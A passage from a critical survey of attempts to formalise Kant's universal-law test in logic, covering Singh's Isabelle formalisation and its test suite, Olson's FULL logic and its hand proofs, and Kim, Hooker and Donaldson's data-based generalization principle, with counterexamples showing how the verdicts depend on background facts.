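Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, examines the only explicit discussion of dilemmas in Kant's published writings and confirms that it leaves no room for genuine ones. He limits conflicts of grounds to ethical duties, and he holds that a defeated ground can still be a valid argument that the agent was right to consider. He also thinks it is hard to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another.

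Kantians can therefore accept Singh's test as long as the obligation operator stands for conclusive duties. This leaves her system without a way to represent grounds. A user who entered the two grounds as obligations would get absurd results from the base logic:

1. Sitting with your parent is obligatory, and so is helping your neighbour. You can't do both, so helping guarantees that you do not sit with your parent, and not sitting with your parent is obligatory too.
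2. Since sitting with your parent is obligatory, so is the weaker "sit with your parent or rob your neighbour".
3. You could fulfil this while not sitting with your parent, by robbing your neighbour. The third condition therefore makes "sit with your parent or rob your neighbour, and do not sit with your parent" obligatory.
4. That guarantees robbing your neighbour, so robbing your neighbour is obligatory.

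The same steps work for anything else that is possible. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) studies it. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) reported a problem with Carmo and Jones's original logic, and they published a revised version in 2022. The derivations here apply to the version Singh used.

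Singh's argument for the distributive property is weaker than Kant's argument against conflicting duties. She says that "you are obligated to do *A* and you are obligated to do *B*" means the same as "you are obligated to do both". People who believe in genuine dilemmas deny this. Someone who has promised to attend two weddings at the same hour seems to have two obligations, either of which he could fulfil, but not a single obligation to be in two places at once.

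The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* makes this objection to standard deontic logic, where two conflicting obligations are equivalent to an obligation to do the impossible. Logics designed to allow conflicts now routinely separate the two. A Kantian can reply that the two promises are only grounds of obligation and that at most one is a duty. This reply relies on Kant's theory of duty, so the distributive property is a substantive Kantian claim that does not follow from the meaning of the English sentences.

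### What a score of eight is worth

Singh checked her formalisation against the tests as she wrote it, an approach she calls test-driven development. In software engineering, this means writing tests for what a program should do and then writing the program to pass them. This helps programmers find mistakes and notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. But the final score mostly shows that the programmer met her own specification, and it is weak evidence of how the system would do on tests written by somebody else.

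Singh says that her tests are "derived from moral intuition and philosophical literature", though in the abstract of her thesis she mentions only the literature. Intuitions are less worrying in a test than in an axiom because everyone can see them in a test. However, a programmer who revises her definitions until the tests pass is fitting the definitions to her intuitions, and those intuitions can then affect verdicts on cases she never tested.

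The comparison with the bare logic is not very informative. The bare logic contains no categorical imperative, so it could not have passed the test of being stronger than itself. It also has no maxims and no rule for when an action is wrong. As a control group, it can show that Singh's additions made a difference, but not that they are Kantian. Kroy's rule is a real competitor, but he set out to formalise only part of the categorical imperative, and its score depends on how Singh translated it.

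The test "The system represents maxims" checks for a feature, so a system could pass it by representing maxims in detail and still judge them all wrongly. Singh describes each test as a sentence in her logic, but whether a program takes maxims as input is a fact about its design.

The tests of conventional and natural acts are about verdicts, but as Singh words them, a system only needs to be *able* to prohibit such acts, so one derivable prohibition may be enough. This matters for natural acts because Korsgaard's practical reading handles killing a rival for a job much better than killing for revenge. The paper doesn't print a proof about killing. The test of conventional acts overlaps with the test of actions that not everyone could perform, since Singh holds that false promising is wrong because its universal practice would destroy promising.

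A more serious weakness is that a system could pass all three tests of what it prohibits by prohibiting everything. None of the eight tests requires the system to permit anything.

The list also has no test for a flaw Singh knows about, which is that adding an irrelevant circumstance to a wrong maxim can make her system judge it permissible, as in the John Doe case. With a ninth test for this, the system would have scored eight out of nine.

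### Why explicit tests are still useful

Because Singh wrote down what she was testing for, critics can argue in detail about whether a formalisation is faithful to Kant, as the objections above do. Before her tests, they could only say that it didn't seem Kantian. A philosopher who believes in genuine dilemmas, for example, can reject the two tests about conflicting duties, keep the other six and recalculate the scores.

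Other researchers can also reuse the tests. In *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, Diekmann (2023) models what he says is a personal interpretation of the categorical imperative in Isabelle, mainly to teach readers how to use the software. He wrote it independently of Singh's list, so scoring it would be a fairer trial of the tests. A low score could mean either that Diekmann's model isn't Kantian or that the tests favour Singh's reading of Kant.

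### Two tests to add

A useful additional test would check that the system permits at least some ordinary maxims. The simplest version is to have Isabelle try to prove that every well-formed maxim is prohibited. If the proof succeeds, something is wrong with the axiom. It would succeed under Singh's printed definitions, so this test would have revealed the problem with well-formedness. The bare logic and Kroy's rule would both pass the equivalent test for actions, because neither requires anything to be prohibited.

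A stricter version would use pairs of maxims. Olson contrasts someone who kills a rival with a knife to get a job with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life. A tester could require the system to derive "prohibited" for the killing and "permissible" for the surgery from the same set of background facts. A system that prohibits everything would get the surgery wrong, and one that permits by default would get the killing wrong if the facts about murder were missing.

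The other test to add would check that the axiom and the assumptions of each case can all be true together. Nitpick can do this, and it would detect contradictions like those behind Singh's verdicts on joking and the murderer at the door. Her proof about lying would still pass, so the tester should also require the situation to include a world in which everyone acts on the maxim.

Nitpick searches only small situations, so its failure to find one where all the assumptions hold would not prove that they conflict. The tester could then use Isabelle to try to derive a contradiction from them.

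## Proofs on paper in a logic of purposes and causes

In April 2026 Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, released a preprint on a new logic for the universal-law test, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). Like Singh, he follows Korsgaard's practical reading, but his logic has separate symbols for causing something, willing it and acting for a purpose, which Singh had to build out of "if … then". He uses it to prove by hand that false promising, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are impermissible. The preprint has not gone through peer review.

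### Actions, causes and purposes

FULL extends first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". It divides things into kinds such as agents and jobs, so a variable can range over agents only. Writing φ and ψ for any two sentences, its main symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(*a*, *x*) | Agent *a* performs action *x* |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | φ brings about ψ |
| Wills(*a*, φ) | Agent *a* wills that φ |
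| For(φ, ψ) | Doing φ for the purpose ψ |

A maxim is a formula that starts with "For". In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to get money to travel:

```
For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))
```

The first part can also be an omission, such as not helping anybody. There is no third part for circumstances.

FULL has six inference rules. The three proofs cite every rule except the first, and they use the other five to supply four principles about rational agents. The symbols below show each principle as the proofs apply it:

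| Principle | In symbols | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: nobody wills both a thing and its opposite | Wills(*a*, ¬φ) → ¬Wills(*a*, φ) | 2 |
| Consequences: whoever wills something also wills what follows from it | If φ → ψ, then Wills(*a*, φ) → Wills(*a*, ψ) | 3 |
| Preconditions: only a living agent can will anything | Wills(*a*, φ) → Alive(*a*) | A case of 4 |
| Means: acting for a purpose involves treating the action as a cause of it | For(φ, ψ) → Causes(φ, ψ) | 5 and 6 |

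For the means principle, Olson cites rule 6 in the proof about promising and rule 5 in the proof about murder.

### From a maxim to a universal law

To turn a maxim into a universal law, a user replaces the names in it with variables:

1. Replace the agent's name with a variable that covers all agents.
2. Replace any other name in the purpose with a variable that covers everything of that kind.
3. Replace names that appear only in the action with "some".
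4. State that whoever wills the purpose performs the action.

In Karli's maxim, her name becomes *a* and Jan's becomes *b*:

```
for every agent a:
    Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → for some agent b: Does(a, falsePromise(b))
```

In English, the law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Jan's name appears only in the action, so the law does not require everyone to deceive Jan.

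The purpose now varies with the person, because each agent wants money for themselves, whereas Singh's definitions vary only the act. Replacing the names also blocks a maxim that applies only to John Doe. But an agent can still choose an unusual purpose. If Karli wants money to visit a disused lighthouse by tandem, the law may apply only to her.

### When a maxim is permissible

The user also supplies a consistent set of background facts, written Γ. The permissibility rule is then:

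*M* is permissible for *a* if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ, Wills(*a*, *M*) and Wills(*a*, the universal law of *M*).

Olson adds a default assumption that a maxim is impermissible if it can't be proved permissible. This doesn't protect against missing facts. Under the rule, the absence of a contradiction is what makes a maxim permissible, so FULL can still permit maxims by default.

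### The false promise in full

The proof uses three background facts, given here with slightly simplified symbols:

```
Fact 1.  for some agent a:  a ≠ karli and Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a))
Fact 2.  for all agents a, b:
         Causes(Does(a, promise(b)), HasTravelMoney(a)) → BelievesPromise(b)
Fact 3.  for every agent b:
         BelievesPromise(b) → for all agents c, d: not Does(c, falsePromise(d))
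```

Fact 1 is that somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money. Fact 2 is that a promise to repay brings in travel money only if the listener believes it. Fact 3 is that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof starts by supposing that Karli wills both her maxim and its universal law:

1. By fact 1, somebody else wills to have travel money. Under the universal law, that person makes a false promise. Karli wills the law, so by the consequences principle she wills that somebody makes a false promise.
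2. By fact 3, if anybody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. So Karli wills that nobody believes them.
3. By fact 2, a promise that nobody believes does not bring in travel money. So Karli wills that no promise to repay brings anyone travel money.
4. False promises are a kind of promise. So Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan does not bring her travel money.
5. By consistency, she does not will that her false promise brings her travel money.
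6. But she also wills her maxim. By the means and consequences principles, she wills that her false promise brings her travel money.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson calls fact 1 a strong assumption and justifies it by saying that Karli can never be completely certain that nobody shares her aim. Strictly, this shows only that someone might share it, but few people would dispute that someone does.

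Fact 3 is much harder to accept, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere ends all trust in promises to repay. Olson recognises that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises, and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most", which ordinary first-order logic lacks.

Fact 3 is also so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. Karli's own maxim is to make a false promise. If willing a maxim includes willing its action, she already wills that somebody makes a false promise, and steps 2 to 7 follow as before. Her maxim and facts 2 and 3 then produce the contradiction without the law or fact 1. Kant, by contrast, holds that the maxim is coherent until the agent also wills it as a law. A weaker fact, that trust ends when *everyone* who wants money makes false promises, would be closer to his argument and would make the proof depend on the law.

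### Murder and never helping

Karli's second maxim is to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, in order to be hired over her and securely possess the job. The proof uses two facts:

- Murdering a rival gets you hired and secure in the job only if nobody murders you.
- Somebody else wills to be hired over Karli for the same job and to be secure in it.

Because the purpose names Jan, the universal law covers every pair of candidates. Under this law, anyone who wills to be hired over another candidate, and to be secure in the job, murders that candidate. Somebody therefore murders Karli, so her own crime does not get her a secure job. As in the false-promise case, she wills both that her action achieves its purpose and that it does not. This proof does need the universal law, since Karli's own action kills Jan and leaves Karli alive.

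Olson says that the practical reading "elegantly handles natural actions" such as murder, but *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* reports that even defenders of the Formula of Universal Law admit they cannot fully solve its problem with killing, or can do so only by using principles from outside the formula. The new proof does not solve this problem, because the user enters the words "securely possess" as part of the maxim. If Karli killed Jan for revenge, being murdered later would not undo her revenge, so no fact like the first one would be plausible.

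The third maxim is to help nobody in order to have time for leisure. This proof also uses two facts:

- Everyone wills to have leisure time.
- No agent is alive unless somebody else helps them.

Olson supports the second fact by pointing out that people need care as infants and doctors when they are ill. Under the universal law, everyone who wills leisure helps nobody. Everyone wills leisure, so nobody helps Karli, and by the second fact she is not alive. So she wills that she is not alive, and by consistency she doesn't will that she is alive. But Olson concludes that she does will to be alive, because only a living agent can will anything.

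Willing the universal law is enough to produce the contradiction, regardless of Karli's own maxim, because willing anything requires being alive. The second fact also goes further than Kant, who thought the human race might survive without help. If the second fact is true, a world where nobody helps has no living agents.

### What else Karli wills

People do not ordinarily will every consequence of what they do. Someone who drives to work wears down her tyres without aiming to. Kleingeld therefore limits her version of the consequences principle to what the agent knows will follow necessarily and immediately.

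Olson's proofs need a stronger principle, one that lets Karli combine what she wills with facts about her world, because the universal law about promising must be combined with fact 1 to imply that somebody makes a false promise. In the proof about helping, she ends up willing a plain fact, that she is alive.

A principle this strong would condemn many innocent maxims. Suppose Karli takes the early train in order to be in Boston by noon. Ben also wills to be in Boston by noon, but he drives, and both of these facts about Ben are in Γ:

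1. The universal law is that everyone who wills to be in Boston by noon takes the early train.
2. Ben wills to be there by noon, so the law implies that he takes the train. Karli wills the law, so she wills that he takes the train.
3. In fact, Ben does not take the train. A material conditional with a true second part is always true, so "if the law holds, Ben does not take the train" is true as well.
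4. By the consequences principle, Karli wills that Ben does not take the train.
5. By consistency, steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so Karli's maxim is impermissible.

Any maxim would fail in this way if Γ included even one person with the same purpose who acted differently. The false promise would then fail regardless of what anyone believed about promises.

Karli is supposed to imagine a world that differs from ours, but the permissibility rule keeps every fact about ours. She should presumably drop the fact that Ben drives and keep the facts about trust. Olson says that the universal law is the only difference between the two worlds, but a law that changes what Ben does must change other facts too. A user would need a policy for deciding which facts to give up, as in Powers's design, which is based on belief revision. Another possible repair is to restrict the consequences principle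 so that plain facts don't count as consequences. The proof about helping would then need another way to get from "Karli is alive" to "Karli wills to be alive".

### Two kinds of contradiction, two kinds of duty

Olson uses the form of the contradiction to tell perfect duties from imperfect ones:

| | Contradiction in conception | Contradiction in the will |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wills | That the action causes its purpose, and that it does not | Something that all willing requires, such as being alive, and its opposite |
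| Resulting duty | Perfect: never do the action for that purpose | Imperfect: adopt the required thing as an end, and so avoid the action sometimes and to some extent |
| Cases | False promise, murder for a job | Never helping |

Singh's system has nothing equivalent, and the idea matches Korsgaard's account of the two contradictions.

As printed, however, the definitions don't separate the cases. Each requires only that a certain pair of statements follows from Γ and the two acts of willing. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so once the false promise has produced one, a user can also derive that Karli wills to be alive and wills not to be alive. Every impermissible maxim therefore meets both definitions, and the only difference is which contradiction is derived first in a particular proof.

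One way to repair this is to use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. That should keep the false promise and never helping in different classes, but the murder maxim could still fall into both. If a user adds the fact that murdered people are not alive, the universal law implies that Karli is not alive, and a second derivation can then finish with the last steps of the proof about helping. The proof that Olson gives fits Korsgaard's view. The second derivation is closer to Barbara Herman's view that killing is a contradiction in the will, which Olson mentions in a footnote.

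### Helping others "in order to have leisure time"

From the third proof, Olson derives that Karli must help somebody. He defines an action as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is impermissible:

Obligatory(For(φ, ψ)) means Impermissible(For(¬φ, ψ))

The proof shows that it is impermissible for Karli to help nobody in order to have leisure. The opposite of helping nobody is helping somebody, so the definition gives:

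```
Obligatory(For(for some agent x: Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))
```

Olson summarises this as "karli must help some agent(s)", which omits the purpose. Read literally, the formula gives Karli a duty to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*. This is a strange duty, since helping people usually uses up leisure, and it is not the one Kant had in mind. The definition reverses the action but keeps the selfish purpose. In the murder case, it likewise gives Karli a duty to refrain from murdering Jan *in order to be hired over her*.

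The maxim that Karli has a duty to act on may even be impermissible. Suppose Γ includes the fact that helping people does not bring her leisure. If she adopts the maxim of helping somebody in order to have leisure, then by the means principle she wills that helping brings her leisure. If the consequences principle carries plain facts over, as in the Boston example, she also wills that it does not. The maxim is then both obligatory and impermissible. The same reasoning would make it immoral to carry a lucky charm in order to win a raffle, although doing so is only foolish.

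The definition of imperfect duties doesn't supply a better purpose. It requires the agent to adopt as an end whatever all willing requires, which here is Karli's own survival, but the duty Kant describes is to care about other people's ends. Karli's survival depends on others helping her, and nothing in the background facts connects it with her helping them. The formalized duty is also very easy to fulfil. One act of help to one person satisfies the formula, which omits the "sometimes and to some extent" in the English explanation.

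A more modest conclusion would be that Karli must not adopt the maxim of never helping others in order to have leisure. Kleingeld stresses that the Formula of Universal Law judges the permissibility of actions only indirectly, and quotes Kant's remark that ethics gives laws "only for maxims of actions". On this view the third proof rules out only that one maxim, and the maxim of never helping others in order to save money would need a separate proof.

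### The surgeon

To show why purposes matter, Olson compares two cases in which Karli makes the same cut. In the first, Karli cuts Jan with a knife to kill her and get the job. In the second, Karli is a surgeon who cuts Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. He says that cutting a willing patient would still save her life if everyone did it, so the surgeon's maxim produces no contradiction and is permissible.

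The comparison is a good argument for including purposes, but it comes without a formal maxim, background facts or a proof. Writing the maxim out reveals a problem. Jan's name appears in the surgeon's purpose, so it becomes a variable that covers everyone, as it did in the murder case. The universal law is then that everyone who wills to save a person's life cuts into that person. Two reasonable facts now produce a contradiction:

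- Jan's husband, who has no medical training, also wills to save her life.
- Surgery saves a patient only if no untrained person is cutting into her as well.

Under the universal law, the husband cuts into Jan. By the second fact, Karli's surgery then does not save Jan. Karli wills this, but by the means principle she also wills that her surgery saves Jan. This contradiction makes operating impermissible. The proof about murder follows the same steps.

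The obvious remedy is to restrict the maxim to trained surgeons. Singh's format can state this restriction as a circumstance, but a user of FULL would have to put it into the description of the action. Leaving out circumstances prevents some tailoring of maxims, but it also leaves out facts that make an ordinary action reasonable.

### Why a program cannot apply the whole rule

A program could confirm that a maxim is impermissible by generating every derivation from the background facts and the two acts of willing, starting with the shortest. If any derivation ends in a contradiction, the program would eventually reach it.

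Confirming that a maxim is permissible means showing that *no* derivation ends in a contradiction, and there are infinitely many derivations. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. This settled David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asked whether such a program exists. light2802 (2021) describes how this limit affects *theorem-prover*, a small open-source program for first-order logic, which will eventually find a proof if there is one but cannot always determine that there is none. The same limit applies to FULL because it contains first-order logic.

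If a program has searched for a week without finding a contradiction in the surgeon's maxim, the maxim may be permissible, or the program may not have searched long enough. A time limit would force an answer, but the verdict would then depend partly on the computer's speed.

The permissibility rule could not be an ordinary axiom in Isabelle either. Under the rule, what FULL proves depends on what it fails to prove, but every step of an Isabelle proof has to follow from earlier ones. A programmer could use one program to search for contradictions and another to give a verdict when the search ends, but if the maxim is permissible, the search might never end.

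Particular cases can be easier. If the user lists every agent and job and states that there are no others, "all" and "some" apply only to finite lists, and a program should usually be able to settle the question. But Olson justifies his facts about rivals by saying that Karli can never be sure who else is out there, which is hard to reconcile with a complete list of agents.

The other standard method is to find a situation in which all the assumptions hold, as Nitpick does. This requires an account of what makes a sentence such as "Karli wills that φ" true in a situation. Olson gives only rules of proof and leaves that account for future work. Without it, a user also can't show in the usual way that the six rules are consistent.

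There appears to be no public code for FULL. Neither the library record of the preprint nor Olson's University of Iowa staff page, *Taylor Olson, PhD*, lists any. He does build software for other work on norms. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a preprint released a month later, describes SocialBot, an AI agent that answers questions about campus events and about what its users like. Users teach it privacy norms in ordinary English. For example, a user called Karli tells it, "You must share my likes about AI", and SocialBot has to take her current norms into account when Jan asks what Karli likes. SocialBot does not put these norms through a universal-law test.

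A computer could still check the three published proofs if someone entered the rules and facts into a prover such as Isabelle and had it derive each contradiction. This would avoid the part of the rule that no program can apply. Anyone can already rerun Singh's proofs because her code is public.

### Two definitions of an effective action

Any formalisation of Korsgaard's reading must define when an action is an effective means to its purpose. Singh's definition only compares the worlds where the agent wills the maxim with those where the goal is achieved, so a lottery win can make working overtime count as ineffective.

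Olson avoids this by using "Causes", since a lottery win does not conflict with the claim that overtime brings in money. Under Singh's definition, someone can also count as willing a maxim merely because its circumstances never arise. Olson prevents this by making "Wills" a separate symbol. He doesn't need Singh's well-formedness condition, which excluded every maxim that the agent ever acts on.

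Olson also treats effectiveness differently from Singh, who writes it into the definition of a universalizable maxim. The permissibility rule in FULL doesn't mention effectiveness, which comes in through the means principle instead. By willing to act for a purpose, Karli commits herself to the claim that her action will achieve it. The contradiction is then between two things she wills, which is how Korsgaard describes it. Olson presents this as an extension of Singh's work that better captures where the idea of effectiveness comes from, and he is right about this.

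The disadvantage is that "Causes" has no definition from which a program could work out whether one thing causes another. Olson plans to explore causal models like those of Lindner and Bentzen, whose software calculates causes. For now, causal claims in FULL depend on the facts the user enters. In the proofs about promising and murder, the crucial fact has the form "this action achieves its purpose only if …", and the universal law makes the condition after "only if" false. A user who enters a different condition can get a different verdict from the same maxim.

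## How the verdicts change when the facts change

Singh and Olson both start their proofs from facts about the world. Changing these facts one at a time and rerunning the universal-law test is one way to find out which of them a verdict depends on. Olson doesn't do this, but anyone can work out the results by hand from his printed rules.

### The facts behind the proofs

Singh's proofs are about lies, jokes and the murderer at the door, and Olson's are about the false promise, murder for a job and never helping anyone. Their facts fall into four groups:

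| Kind | Fact | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A promise to repay brings in money only if the listener believes it | False promise |
| Causal | Murdering a rival gets you hired and secure in the job only if nobody murders you | Murder |
| Causal | Nobody is alive unless somebody else helps them | Never helping |
| Causal | The lie protects the victim only if the murderer believes she is out | Murderer at the door |
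| Psychological | Someone who thinks you are lying does not believe what you say | Murderer at the door |
| Psychological | If everyone acts on a maxim, people expect it of anyone who takes himself to be in its circumstances | Murderer at the door |
| Institutional | People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones | False promise |
| Institutional | If everyone utters a statement as a falsehood, nobody believes it | Lies and jokes |
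| Other people's aims | Somebody else wills to have travel money | False promise |
| Other people's aims | Somebody else wills to be hired over Karli for the same job | Murder |
| Other people's aims | Everyone wills to have leisure time | Never helping |

The distinction between psychological and institutional facts is rough, since the two institutional facts are also about belief. I count those two separately because they describe what sustains a practice such as promising.

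None of these facts is moral. They don't contain "ought" or "wrong", and someone with no moral views could accept or reject each of them on the evidence. Olson's proof uses "murder", which many people define as wrongful killing, but it works just as well with "kill".

Kantian philosophers rely on similar facts. In *Is Kantian Ethics Self-Refuting?*, a reply to Millgram, Glasgow says that Kantians use deep facts about human agents in particular when they look for contradictions in the will. One such fact is that nobody survives without help, and Olson's proof about helping would fail for beings who never needed help.

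Facts also affect how a user words the maxim. Singh discusses a man who resolves to marry another man in order to share his life with him. Critics worry that if the circumstance in his maxim is being a man, the maxim fails the test, because reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the circumstance should be that he loves the other man. Singh points out that a user can only arrive at this version if they know that people generally marry for love.

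Olson's false promise example is a better test of how facts affect the verdict than Singh's work. Changing Singh's facts would show little, because Isabelle's proofs use none of her facts about belief or trust. Olson's three facts are the borrower fact (somebody else wills to have travel money), the belief fact (a promise brings in money only if the listener believes it) and the trust fact (people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones).

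### Permission by default

Suppose the user enters no facts. Under Olson's rule, a maxim is permissible if willing it together with its universal law produces no contradiction.

We can show that no contradiction follows by translating Olson's symbols into ordinary logic. We read "Karli wills that φ" as "φ is true", and we read "φ causes ψ" and "doing φ for the purpose ψ" as "φ and ψ are both true". We also assume that everybody is alive. This is a very poor account of willing and causing, but all six of Olson's rules hold under it. For example, the rule that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite becomes the truism that nothing is both true and false. So if his rules could produce a contradiction, the translated assumptions would contradict each other in ordinary logic. We can rule that out by finding one situation in which those assumptions are all true.

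Suppose Karli makes a false promise to Jan and has her travel money, and nobody else has any. The universal law for her maxim, "everyone who has travel money makes a false promise to somebody", is true in this situation, so the false promise is permissible. The same method shows that murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are also permissible when the user enters no facts.

The user can also leave out Olson's facts one at a time:

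| Facts entered | Verdict on the false promise |
|---|---|
| All three | Impermissible |
| All except the borrower fact | Impermissible |
| All except the belief fact | Permissible |
| All except the trust fact | Permissible |
| None | Permissible |

The borrower fact makes no difference because the trust fact is so strong that Karli's own false promise is enough to destroy trust. Without the trust fact, everyone could promise falsely and every lender could still believe them. Without the belief fact, lenders could lend money in return for promises they don't believe.

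In standard Kantian doctrine, a maxim is permissible when universalizing it produces no contradiction, and Glasgow states the test this way. A philosopher applies the test to the world as it actually works, but a program can use only the facts someone has entered. It would therefore be more accurate for the program to print "no contradiction follows from these facts" than "permissible".

A user can also get permission by default if they describe the action in an unusual way. Olson gives the example of describing Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells. The description is true, and he accepts that the maxim may then come out as permissible. His facts are about murder, so they don't apply to destroying cells unless the user adds a fact that connects the two.

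### One broken promise

With all three facts restored, an honest promise is permissible. Karli may promise to repay Jan, and mean it, in order to get travel money, because there is a possible situation in which everyone who wills travel money makes an honest promise, the listeners believe them, and they get the money.

Then add one more fact: Ben once made a false promise to Ann.

1. By the trust fact, nobody believes promises to repay.
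2. By the belief fact, no promise to repay brings anyone travel money.
3. Karli wills whatever follows from anything else she wills. Olson's "if … then" is the material conditional, so a true statement follows from everything. She therefore wills that no promise to repay brings anyone travel money.
4. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her honest promise brings her travel money.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so her honest promise is impermissible.

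A single lie by a stranger has made honest borrowing wrong for everybody. If the user also enters that Dan once got travel money by promising to repay it, the facts become inconsistent. Dan's lender must have believed him, so by the trust fact nobody has ever made a false promise, which contradicts the fact about Ben. Olson's rule requires consistent facts, so the user can't apply it. In the real world, some people break their promises and others get loans by promising, so the trust fact is false.

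Olson credits Powers with the point that promising survives occasional defeats. The words "few" and "most", which Olson plans to add to FULL, are generalized quantifiers and can compare the sizes of groups. "Most A are B", for instance, is true when more A are B than are not. The trust fact could then be:

```
for most agents a who will HasTravelMoney(a):
    for some agent b: Does(a, falsePromise(b))
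→ for every agent c: not BelievesPromise(c)
```

In English, if most people who will to have travel money make false promises, nobody believes promises to repay. Ben's lie no longer matters, because he is only one of the people who will to have the money. Karli's false promise is still impermissible:

1. She wills the universal law, so she wills that everyone who wills travel money makes a false promise.
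2. Her maxim includes willing the money herself, so there is at least one such person. If all of them make false promises, then most of them do.
3. By the new trust fact, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
4. By the belief fact, she wills that her promise does not bring her travel money, which contradicts her maxim.

The proof now needs the universal law, as Kant's argument does. Karli's own promise isn't enough to destroy trust because, given the borrower fact, somebody else also wills the money, and one person out of two is not "most".

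Olson would need to add rules of proof for "most", and someone would have to decide whether "most" is the right threshold. Lenders might stop trusting promises when a tenth of borrowers lie, or they might keep trusting them when more than half do, if they can seize the borrower's property. Powers's commonsense design needs no threshold, because lenders can believe promises by default, and one person's lie is hardly a reason to doubt someone else's promise.

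### Karli doesn't have the money yet

People usually act to get something they don't already have. If Karli needs travel money, it seems harmless to enter the fact that she has none. But then:

1. Acting on her maxim means that she makes the promise and that the promise causes her to have the money. By Olson's first rule, if an action causes something and the agent does it, that thing is true. So her maxim implies that she has the money.
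2. She wills her maxim, so she wills that she has the money.
3. In fact she doesn't have it. Since a true statement follows from everything, she also wills that she doesn't have it.
4. Nobody can will both, so her maxim is impermissible.

This argument works for any maxim whose purpose the agent hasn't yet achieved, so it also prohibits working overtime to earn money and operating on a patient to save her life. None of its premises are about lies or the universal law.

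Olson could repair this by adding times to FULL, which has none, because having no money on Monday is compatible with having some on Friday. But this would not help with facts about what other people do. In the earlier example of the early train to Boston, Karli's maxim was impermissible because Ben, who also wills to be there by noon, drives instead.

Another repair is to restrict the rule that Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills. Olson describes this rule as a monotonicity rule of a kind common in modal logic. Such rules normally cover only what logic alone can prove. Under that restriction, Karli could not combine her will with any background facts, and all three of Olson's impermissible maxims would become permissible.

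A less drastic restriction would let her use general facts, such as those about trust, but no facts about particular people. This would exclude her lack of money, Ben's lie and his drive to Boston. The false promise remains impermissible, even though the printed proof starts from a fact about the borrower that this restriction excludes.

Never helping anyone also remains impermissible. Olson's proof requires Karli to will that she is alive, and this must now follow without the particular fact that she is alive. Her maxim implies that she is alive, because acting for a purpose includes willing that purpose, and only a living agent can will anything.

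However, murder becomes permissible. Olson's proof needs the fact that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli, and he remarks that she can be quite certain that Jan does. But this is a fact about a particular person, and if Karli can't use it, she can imagine a world where nobody else wants the job, so nobody murders her and her plan works. A good repair would have to let her use Jan's wish for the job but not her own lack of money.

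### Sunday tennis

The tennis player who goes to the courts while everyone else is at church is doing nothing wrong. If Karli does the same, her maxim is:

```
For(Does(karli, playSundayAtTen), HasFreeCourt(karli))
```

The universal law is that everyone who wills to have a free court plays at ten on Sunday. The proof needs one fact, which is that playing at ten on Sunday gets you a free court only if someone else who wills to have one doesn't play then. This fact has the same form as Olson's belief fact, and it is true wherever there are more players than places on the courts.

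1. Under the universal law, everyone who wills a free court plays at ten on Sunday.
2. By the fact about courts, playing then does not get anybody a free court. Karli wills this.
3. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that playing then gets her a free court.
4. This is a contradiction, so her maxim is impermissible.

FULL therefore wrongly forbids Sunday tennis. The verdict also depends on how many courts the town has. If the council built enough courts for everybody, the fact would no longer hold and Karli would be permitted to play.

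A user could avoid this by leaving out the fact about courts, but the result would be permission by default. The omission would also be hard to justify, because the fact about courts is causal and non-moral, just like the fact that a promise works only if the listener believes it, and is at least as well supported. The best explanation for entering the fact about promises but not the one about courts is that the user already knows which maxim is wrong.

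### Letting data decide

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes separating the moral part of the test from the factual part. An ethical principle produces a factual claim about each proposed action, called a test proposition, whose truth is then assessed using data or machine learning. The principles come from *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018), which presents its approach as one that doesn't need to deal with conflicting intuitions.

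The division exists because facts about how people behave do not by themselves show how anyone ought to behave. Kim and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. In their design, machine learning "does none of the normative work".

They apply the principles to *action plans*. A plan consists of the agent's reasons *C* and an action *A*, and the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action. The generalization principle, which has its roots in the Formula of Universal Law, requires this to be true:

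◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here "C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)" means that person *x* regards the reasons as justifying the action, "P" means "it is physically possible that", and "◇ₐ" means "agent *a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have the same plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* acts on them.

Their main example is stealing a watch from an open display:

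1. The agent's reasons are that he would like an item on display and that he can get away with stealing it. The action is stealing it. The plan mentions an item rather than a watch, because it should contain the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action.
2. The test proposition is that he can rationally believe the following to be possible: everyone steals when these reasons apply, and he still wants the item, can still get away with stealing it, and steals it.
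3. Kim and colleagues suggest finding out whether this is true by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.
4. The owners would presumably install security measures. He could then no longer get away with the theft, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

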